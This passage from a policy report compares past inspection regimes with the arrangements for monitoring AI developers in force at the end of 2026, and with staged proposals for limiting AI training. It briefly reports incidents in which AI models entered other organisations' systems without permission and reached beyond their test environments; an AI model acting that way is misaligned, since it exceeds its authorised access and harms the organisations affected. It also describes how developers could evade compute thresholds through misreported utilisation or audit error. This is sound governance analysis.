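What the monitored party stood to gain matches the outcomes better than any other column. All seven regimes that ended in replacement or strengthening offered something substantial, while the North Korea panel and the biological weapons unit offered little or nothing. Iraq fits badly, because it stood to gain an end to severe sanctions and still obstructed inspectors for years. The match is also somewhat suspect, because anyone who fills in this column already knows how each case ended. For example, if the test ban entered into force, "limits on rivals" would look like a powerful incentive.

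Power alone does not easily explain Intelsat, where the United States gave up a majority it could have kept by stalling. Its wider interest in keeping its partners can explain the decision. But if one can always find a wider interest to explain a concession after the fact, this kind of explanation is very hard to disprove.

Whether a regime continues or ends by default affects who has to act to end it. Of the nine regimes that would continue by default, only those in Germany and Iraq lapsed, because the governments behind them chose to withdraw or close them. The four that would end without renewal had mixed outcomes. A single government could end either the North Korea panel or the biological weapons unit by blocking renewal, yet only the panel has closed. A likely reason is that the unit cannot check anybody's declarations, which gives governments little reason to close it.

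In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, organisations with majority voting had a high risk of death in their first years, but after about a decade they were less likely to die than those that decided by consensus. This may be because stable majorities form over time. But every party to the interim Iran deal had a veto, yet they reached a stronger agreement in about two years.

Capacity fits the cases in the table least well. The Allied commission in Germany lapsed despite having about 1,400 people, while the biological weapons unit persists with three. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies twenty-one large organisations that have closed since 1815. The kind of staff may matter as much as the number. Debre and Dijkstra did not count temporary contract staff, partly because such people have less at stake in an organisation's survival. The same is probably true of the officers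 in Germany and the inspectors UNSCOM borrowed from governments, who had careers to return to. It also seems too strong to expect organisations in general to reinforce themselves. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier (2024), in *To reform or to replace?*, count about 60 organisations that legal successors directly replaced in the past century, even though new institutions are hard to negotiate.

A shock does not reliably produce reform. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme led to stronger nuclear safeguards. But the 1926 revelations about German rearmament did not keep inspectors in Germany, North Korea's nuclear tests did not bring the test ban into force, and the exposure of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes did not lead to an inspectorate for such weapons. The IAEA had advantages in 1991 that the biological weapons negotiators lacked, including existing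 inspectors and a board that could approve some changes without every state's consent. This suggests that a shock helps most when a capable body already exists and no single government can stop it from adapting. That reading is plausible but rests mainly on one success.

### The cases that are missing

Five of the seven strictly interim regimes in the table were replaced or strengthened, but this probably overstates the true rate because successes are more likely to be remembered. For example, if 30 of 100 weak regimes grew stronger, and historians remembered 80% of those and 30% of the rest, the known cases would consist of 24 successes and 21 others. The success rate would appear to be 53% instead of 30%. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes the same bias in research on NATO. Many scholars have tried to explain why the alliance survived the end of the Cold War, but few have compared it with alliances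 that dissolved once the threat receded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also warns that studies of single cases or narrow groups cannot explain in general why organisations die.

The table also omits regimes that governments never agreed to, such as the Baruch Plan, which failed in 1946, and limits on the great powers' aircraft between the world wars. Without such cases, the table can show what became of weak regimes, but not whether governments would have done better to hold out for strong ones. That comparison would require cases in which governments refused a weak regime they could have had, and a way to judge how weak an agreement they could have reached.

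Whether a regime counts as replaced, strengthened or left in place also depends on when it is assessed. In 1990, GATT was still provisional and IAEA safeguards still rested on rules from 1971, so both would have counted as left in place. Gray gives the example of the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation that met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. The test-ban commission may also be classified differently in another thirty years.

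Even a complete list of this length could not separate the causes. The table includes five possible ones: the monitored party's gain, the default rule, blocking votes, shocks and capacity. It leaves out at least two more, namely whether the main states were allies and how easily a violator could hide the activity. If each of these seven factors could only be present or absent, there would be

2⁷ = 128

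possible combinations, and thirteen cases can cover at most a tenth of them. Two cases that differed in only one factor would be more informative than a longer list, but no pair in the table comes that close. Even the chemical weapons and test-ban commissions, which began within four years of each other and had many of the same members, differed in what the United States wanted from the two treaties as well as in their entry-into-force rules.

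## Monitoring of AI developers in force at the end of 2026

In December 2026 most arrangements for monitoring AI developers had applied for less than eighteen months, so their outcomes, unlike those of the thirteen earlier regimes, can't yet be judged. Their terms already show what developers can be required to do under each one and what its founders expected to come next. Only an American reporting duty has a known outcome. It began and ended before most of the others existed, and it dealt with training runs more directly than almost anything since.

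### The American reporting duty that lapsed

Joe Biden created the reporting duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to describe the training, its protection against theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

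A cluster counted as large if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example reach exactly that figure (100,000 × 10¹⁵). The Commerce Department would have received one report about the cluster and another about the run, and could have compared them, although the order did not provide for inspections. A cluster of 10,000 chips would not have required either report, because it reaches only 10¹⁹ operations a second and 90 days of training on it comes to only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

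These thresholds were interim and applied only until the department defined better ones. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. He could do this without a vote in Congress because the reporting duty rested on a presidential order rather than a statute. The duty lapsed, and no other federal duty to report training runs replaced it.

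### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission is the strongest regulator now monitoring AI developers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it. The run in the earlier example passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3, so the notice would be due by about day 17, with more than ten weeks of training left. In practice the notice could be due earlier, because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be when it reserves the chips. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only if they put the model on the European market.

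A developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the parameters and report serious incidents. It must also record the compute, time and energy used in training, and give this record to the Commission on request. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

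The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its access is limited to the model, and the Act sets up no routine inspection of data centres. If a run took 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, the developer could bring it under the 10²⁵ threshold by falsely reporting 30% utilisation. The Commission can partly compensate for this by designating a model on the basis of its abilities, whatever the FLOP count.

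The Act has no expiry date, but it requires reviews. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether its AI Office, which does the monitoring, needs more powers and staff. A report on the whole Act is due a year later. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, but the Act sets no timetable for doing so. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of those two bodies opposes renewal.

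The interim part of the European system is a code of practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Developers may rely on the code until a harmonised standard replaces it. Harmonised standards are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The code is already in use, but its replacement has no deadline. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, but it still has the same legal duties under the Act.

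### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model when they release it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

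None of this requires a developer to announce that a run has begun. The example run passes California's threshold on the twenty-ninth day, but the public might learn about the model only when the company releases it months later. Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which covers part of this gap, but the act gives the office no inspectors to check what it receives.

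A published framework may also differ from the one a company follows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law while keeping its own safety policy alongside it. A company might have an innocent reason for this: it can face penalties for breaking the legal document, so it will draft that document cautiously. But a regulator who reads only the legal document may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

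From 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, but the legislature would have to make any changes. The state's emergency office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if it is at least as strict. This would let a national regime take over incident reporting without a gap, much as the Coal and Steel Community took over the Ruhr Authority's work, but no suitable federal rule exists.

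New York and Illinois have also passed AI laws. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027, so they were not yet in force at the end of 2026. The act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Congress could override all of these state laws, and some members have tried to stop states from regulating AI.

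### The White House accord

Federal policy under Trump relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

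Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. But each company monitors its own training runs, and the accord does not require it to tell anyone how much compute they use.

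The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and does not identify the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not specify a single method of testing.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for these commitments, which Channel NewsAsia (2026) lists from a White House statement. The companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they would introduce controls on what their models can reach, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, but each would only "aim to" have its board committee meet by then.

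With these dates, outsiders can tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the audit's quality. The companies hire the auditors they are supposed to answer to, and the accord leaves the companies to develop common standards. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, a long-standing problem for monitoring bodies without independent funding. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but the law sets their duties and provides penalties for bad audits.

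As the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording does not commit anyone to write a law, or to consider one by a particular date. The Intelsat agreements of 1964, by contrast, required a report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969.

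### Federal bodies with little power

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Force will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, a deadline that falls in February 2027. By mid-October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That demand appears to rest on political pressure, since neither the accord nor the Force's coordinating role creates a legal duty to report.

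The government tests some models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with a centre in the Commerce Department, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary pre-release reviews. They finished it by the August deadline, but according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*, the White House would not say whether it planned to publish it. Unless the framework was published, developers who had not been briefed on it would have had to decide whether to join without seeing its terms.

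The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay for twenty senior AI engineers at the lowest industry salary given earlier, with nothing left for equipment. The centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear politics will shape its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. The centre examines models that companies choose to hand over and has no power to find the ones they withhold.

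### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outsiders more access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators were supposed to have access like an employee's.

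An evaluator with that access could learn about a run while it was under way, ask the engineers about it and see results that the company would not publish. Among existing arrangements, this comes closest to the resident inspectors at Votkinsk. But those inspectors had treaty rights and the factory's managers could not send them home, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to admit and what those evaluators can see.

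Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but reports that neither has given them the full access it promised. He puts this down to the cost and trouble of protecting trade secrets. This trade-off between transparency and security arose even though the companies volunteered and chose their own evaluators. A government that sends inspectors into a rival's data centre should expect much more resistance.

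In his second essay, Amodei moves from voluntary commitments to law. He proposes five minimum elements for legislation, including risk assessments with independent audits, compulsory testing, and embedded evaluators. He argues that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He accepts that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead.

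Mowshowitz supports most of these proposals but doubts that a risk report can do much against a company determined to evade it. If the developer writes the report and can influence what counts as adequate, an audit may confirm only that the document exists. Embedded evaluators could help because they would know what a report left out. If the company were unwilling, they would need a legal right to enter and to tell a regulator what they found, which is presumably why Amodei wants them in a statute.

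### The Paris call

In November 2026, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies, which according to BetaKit include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose the abilities and risks of their most capable models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong.

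The Paris call has members from several countries, unlike the White House accord, but it is no easier to enforce. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed it, and Google and Meta have stayed out. It remains open to new signatories, so its membership may grow. Its disclosure promises largely overlap with the legal duties of companies subject to the AI Act, so the call may add most in countries that have no comparable law.

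### The US-China channel and dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The American text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Both governments promised another exchange in November.

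The incidents of that summer suggest a use for the channel. If an AI agent from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, the first country's government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. He also thought the channel would need technical staff. Two days before the two presidents met in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

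Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had modest aims for the talks. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place.

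There is no public evidence that the channel or the dialogue is used to monitor training runs in either country. A government decides what to send through an incident channel after something has gone wrong, so the channel would not reveal a run that caused no trouble, however large, or one that the government wanted to hide.

It might still lead to something stronger, because officials who exchange warnings would need common definitions and personal contacts. But *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Other American policy that month seems to justify his scepticism. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips,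 including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### China's domestic oversight

China regulates its own developers under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how workers labelled it. Officials can order corrections or suspend the service.

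These powers go further than California's because officials can carry out inspections and stop a service. But the rules have no compute threshold and do not cover models developed but not offered to the public in China, so a very large run for internal use could fall outside them. The rules also serve a different purpose from most rules on advanced AI, because much of the assessment concerns the content a service might generate.

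In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor writes that Chinese officials worry about powerful American cyber tools that China cannot obtain, which could leave its networks exposed. This may give China its own reason to want agreed practices on misuse and crisis communication. The same contributor expects Beijing to keep speeding up the use of AI agents, so it may prefer rules on incidents to rules that would slow its developers.

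### Which arrangements are interim

Only the European code of practice clearly meets this report's definition of an interim regime, because developers already use it and the AI Act specifies what will replace it. The Act and the American state laws are permanent rules under review. China's 2023 measures are called interim but have no expiry date or designated successor, whereas GATT's "provisional" rules began with a plan for a trade organisation.

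The White House accord comes close to being an interim measure, but the people who wrote it said only that legislation might make sense. Amodei's essays do not make the embedded evaluators interim either, because a company's chief executive can ask for a law but cannot promise one. Trump has announced that joint guardrails will follow the US-China talks, but the two governments have published no working rules for those guardrails to replace.

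The table sets out the terms of each arrangement, with the lapsed American duty first for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who is watched | Disclosures | Who checks | After a breach | Expiry or review | Named successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty, 2023–25 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; owners of large clusters | Planned and current training, security, test results, cluster location and size | Commerce Department, from companies' reports | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | None; revoked January 2025 | A Commerce Department rule, never completed |
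| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of passing the threshold, training records, incidents | European Commission and experts it appoints | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of the model | No expiry; reviews in 2028 and 2029 | None |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Details of how they meet the Act's duties | European Commission | The Act's penalties, if the developer has broken the Act | Until a standard replaces it; no date | Harmonised standards |
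| California law | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, model reports, internal risks, incidents | State offices, from companies' reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No expiry; yearly advice from 2027 | None; a federal rule could replace incident reporting |
| New York law, main duties from 2027 | Large developers of the most capable models | Safety framework and incidents | Office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No expiry | None |
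| White House accord | Six companies | Reports to each company's own board | Internal teams and auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty | No expiry; first dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | None; a law "may make sense" |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever access each company allows | The evaluators | No legal penalty | At each company's discretion | None; Amodei proposes a law |
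| Paris call | Ten companies at first | Models' abilities, limits and risks; early warnings | Some independent testers | Unclear | Open to new signatories | None |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Nobody directly | Incidents a government chooses to report | Nobody named | None stated | Further talks expected | "Joint guardrails", without details |
| China's 2023 measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Security assessment, algorithm filing, training data on inspection | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Warnings, corrections, suspension | No expiry | None |

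## Proposals for monitoring AI training in stages

Most of the arrangements in force at the end of 2026 have no named replacement. Researchers have proposed replacements by drafting sequences in which modest monitoring leads to stricter rules. Some start with a company's own accounts, others with a deal between the United States and China. Most are precise about what should happen at each stage but vague about what would make anyone move to the next.

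### Audited accounts of how companies use their chips

The least demanding sequence begins with AI companies publishing audited accounts of how they use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that these accounts cover all of a company's computing, including small experiments and research done by AI systems. Lifland argues that if governments delayed only the large training runs, companies would keep improving their algorithms, and capabilities would jump once the runs resumed. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop.

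*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a company logs the chip-hours each job uses, the type of chip, who ran the job and, for research, the code and data. Staff and AI tools then sort the jobs into capability research (which helps produce more capable models), other research (mainly on safety) and work for customers. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

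Suppose a company has 100,000 chips of one type. In two weeks they provide

100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million chip-hours

The company logged 18 million hours of capability research, 2 million of safety research, 9 million of customer use and 3 million of idle chip time. These add up to 32 million of the 33.6 million total, so the auditor has to ask about the missing 1.6 million. If nobody can explain them, the auditor can say only that capability research took between 54% and 58% of the total, depending on how many of the missing hours belong to it.

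Most large developers use several types of chip, which makes the calculation less certain. If half of a company's chips are old ones that serve customers and half are new ones that do research, research takes 67% of the compute when a new chip counts as two old ones, but 75% when it counts as three. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion rates they use. They also want descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, so that readers can judge whether the company has classified them fairly. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They concede that they cannot define the category precisely and that many cases are borderline.

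Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would withstand determined cheating, which a company would have more reason to attempt once the figures were used to limit its research. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. This estimate is based on argument rather than a trial, and it assumes that the measures are in place and work as intended. If 6% means a share of all the company's compute, it equals 6,000 chips in the example, enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days at 40% utilisation. Accounts this accurate could show whether a company had cut its research by half, but they could not rule out a single forbidden run.

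Companies already do some of this accounting for investors. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic divided its $8.9 billion compute bill for half a year into research and development, which took most of it, and serving customers, estimated at less than a third. Investors can sue over false statements in these filings. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's law requires, then move them to financial filings or to a regulation with serious penalties.

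### From disclosure to a limit

The next step would be to move chips away from capability research. In an example from Larsen and Dean's post introducing the proposal, the share of compute that contributes to capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating rate, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" and would use the year to put a more durable regime in place. An error of 6% of total compute would let a company spend 21% on capability research instead of 15%, so the delay might be shorter than they estimate.

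No date or event would trigger the cap. Larsen and Dean hope that companies will compete to show restraint once they can prove it, and that a tested method will be ready if a legislature later requires a cap. If companies agreed on a cap among themselves, American courts might treat the joint slowdown as competitors conspiring to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. A company could presumably limit its own research without that risk, but it would fall behind its rivals. The second step therefore probably needs the government, though the first does not.

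The American think tank IFP proposes that policymakers specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company would have to shift resources, for example towards spreading existing AI more widely, only if it crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless. But someone has to measure whether a company has crossed a threshold, and a company near one would have a reason to dispute the measurement. Lifland prefers a fixed cap on research compute, which depends less on such judgements.

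*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours a cap on research compute over blunter measures such as six-month pauses in training and bans on new data centres. However, a cap needs continuous access to a company's records, while a complete halt leaves much less to classify.

### Plan A: a halt, then joint regulation

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a halt near the beginning. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040.

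The two countries first declare their computing infrastructure publicly. Then the whole world stops training new models, while companies continue to run the ones they have. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called Total Research Transparency. Developers must publish their algorithms and let others examine their models, so each government can object to research it considers dangerous. Developers keep the models' parameters secret, because anyone who obtained them could remove the safeguards or use the models in a hidden project.

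A complete halt is simpler to check than a limit, since inspectors only have to establish that the chips cannot train. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers replacing the fast cables between racks of chips, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with links that carry about 100 megabytes a second. If each step of a training run has to send 2 terabytes between racks, roughly one update for a model with a trillion parameters, the transfer takes five seconds over the fast cables and more than five and a half hours over the slow links. The slow links could still carry answers to users, which are mostly text. Newer training techniques that exchange results less often would weaken this check.

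Other simple checks are less ready. Inspectors might want to erase a half-finished model from a rack's memory, but to be sure it was gone they would have to wipe more than 99.99% of the memory, which may be impossible if the hardware has storage that outsiders don't know about. Another method keeps the chips or their memory busy with a set calculation, leaving no capacity for training. This is probably practical, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version.

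Plan A also includes an unusual precaution against the deal collapsing. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other side. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, accepts that more data centres would make a renewed race faster if this precaution did not work. Agreeing to it would be a major concession for both governments, since the data centres would hold some of their most valuable equipment.

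Training resumes once the governments that agreed to halt it complete a negotiation, which they do in the scenario. The group expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly, but it also assumes that the United States acts in the best interests of itself and the world.

A month later, members of the group suggested starting at home instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four measures, which they would mostly introduce in order of difficulty:

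- The government temporarily bans improvements to the most capable models, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Companies may resume research but must devote at least, say, 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research. To avoid disputes over what counts as safety research, auditors check only that the company publishes its code and results.
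- As an alternative to those minimums, companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- Independent assessors estimate the danger each company poses, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month.

The numbers are illustrative, and the last would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit is the best of the four if governments can implement it competently, but also the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. They think the United States could impose a pause immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. They would then extend domestic rules to an international agreement as soon as feasible.

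### MIRI's six stages

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, has drafted the strictest of these agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

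Governments were nowhere near accepting such terms in 2025, so Scher and colleagues include an appendix on how governments might come to accept them, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The scenario begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries start tracking chips, publish a limited amount of what they find, and fund research on verification.

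In the second stage, the two governments set up secure lines between senior officials and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. They also notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. In the third stage, they negotiate the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries join in safety commitments. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth and last, it builds superintelligence safely.

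By the end of 2026, the two countries had agreed to a channel for AI incidents, a second-stage measure, but had not announced any exchange of data centre locations or notices of training runs. The appendix gives no dates or tests for moving between stages. Scher and colleagues instead expect governments to take more demanding measures as political will grows.

They are much more exact about what would follow once the full agreement took effect. Authorities would register the largest groups of chips first:

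| Chips in the group (H100s or equivalent) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match how long each group would need to complete a forbidden run. The calculation assumes that every chip achieves about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, two and a half times the rate in the earlier example, so it allows for cheats who use their chips efficiently. But governments could register every large site on the first day only if they had already located them all. Outside researchers had located only a small share of the world's frontier chips by 2026, though intelligence agencies may know more.

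The draft's most controversial feature is that it would also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors cannot monitor every computer. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organisations and protection for whistleblowers. They consider such restrictions generally a bad idea but think this one is necessary.

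A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a technical body would do the monitoring and could revise thresholds unless the council objected. This would let the rules keep up with technology better than a threshold fixed in law. But a challenge inspection would also need the whole council's approval, so either of the two countries most able to build superintelligence could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection much harder to block. To partly compensate, Scher and colleagues would give both countries all the technical body's data and let each run its own verification.

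### An international AI agency

Other proposals start with an institution open to many countries, usually modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW. Belfield's sequence begins with domestic regulation of the largest training runs. An international agency would then harmonise the national rules and check that governments applied them. Finally, an agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. Nuclear safeguards spread partly because countries accepted inspection in return for reactors and fuel, and access to chips would be a similar incentive. That incentive would do less to persuade the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China if it learns to make its own.

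Such an agency could use the automatic trigger for inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. It is the only trigger among these proposals that works without a new political decision, but it applies only to individual inspections. Governments would still have to agree to create the agency and to extend its powers.

An agency could begin by counting chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists both the amount of compute and its allocation as things that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify than the allocation. Harack and colleagues think that reliable checks on how an unwilling operator uses its chips are still years away.

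### Comparing the sequences

| Proposal | Main cost | Technical readiness | US-China agreement | Who decides the next step | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified disclosures | Auditors at first, then lost research under a cap | Logging is possible now; auditing against determined cheats is untested | Not needed | Companies, then legislators | Companies publish accounts without a limit |
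| Plan A | A worldwide halt, then new data centres and the loss of trade secrets | Declarations and slower cables are available; other checks are unproven | Needed from the start | The American and Chinese governments | A halt with no agreed way to resume |
| MIRI's stages | Little in the first two; very high from the fourth | Early stages use declarations; the ban needs inspectors beside the chips | Needed from the start | The two governments, then their council | Notices, yearly reports and secure lines |
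| International agency | Inspectors and some loss of secrecy | Counting chips is feasible; checking their use is harder | Not needed to open, but needed for wide coverage | Member states | An agency with few powers or few members |

Monitoring would cost little to run compared with the losses from limiting research. Paying the hundred inspectors in the earlier estimate for a year at the lowest industry salary would cost less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in six months. Governments and companies are therefore more likely to resist the limits on research and the exposure of their secrets than the cost of inspectors.

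On paper, MIRI's full draft agreement needs the least new technology, because Scher and colleagues would let inspectors stay beside the chips until better devices exist. However, rival governments are reluctant to grant that access. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, another MIRI paper, proposes adding equipment to existing data centres to reduce the access required. Devices built into the chips would reduce it further, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take years to develop and spread.

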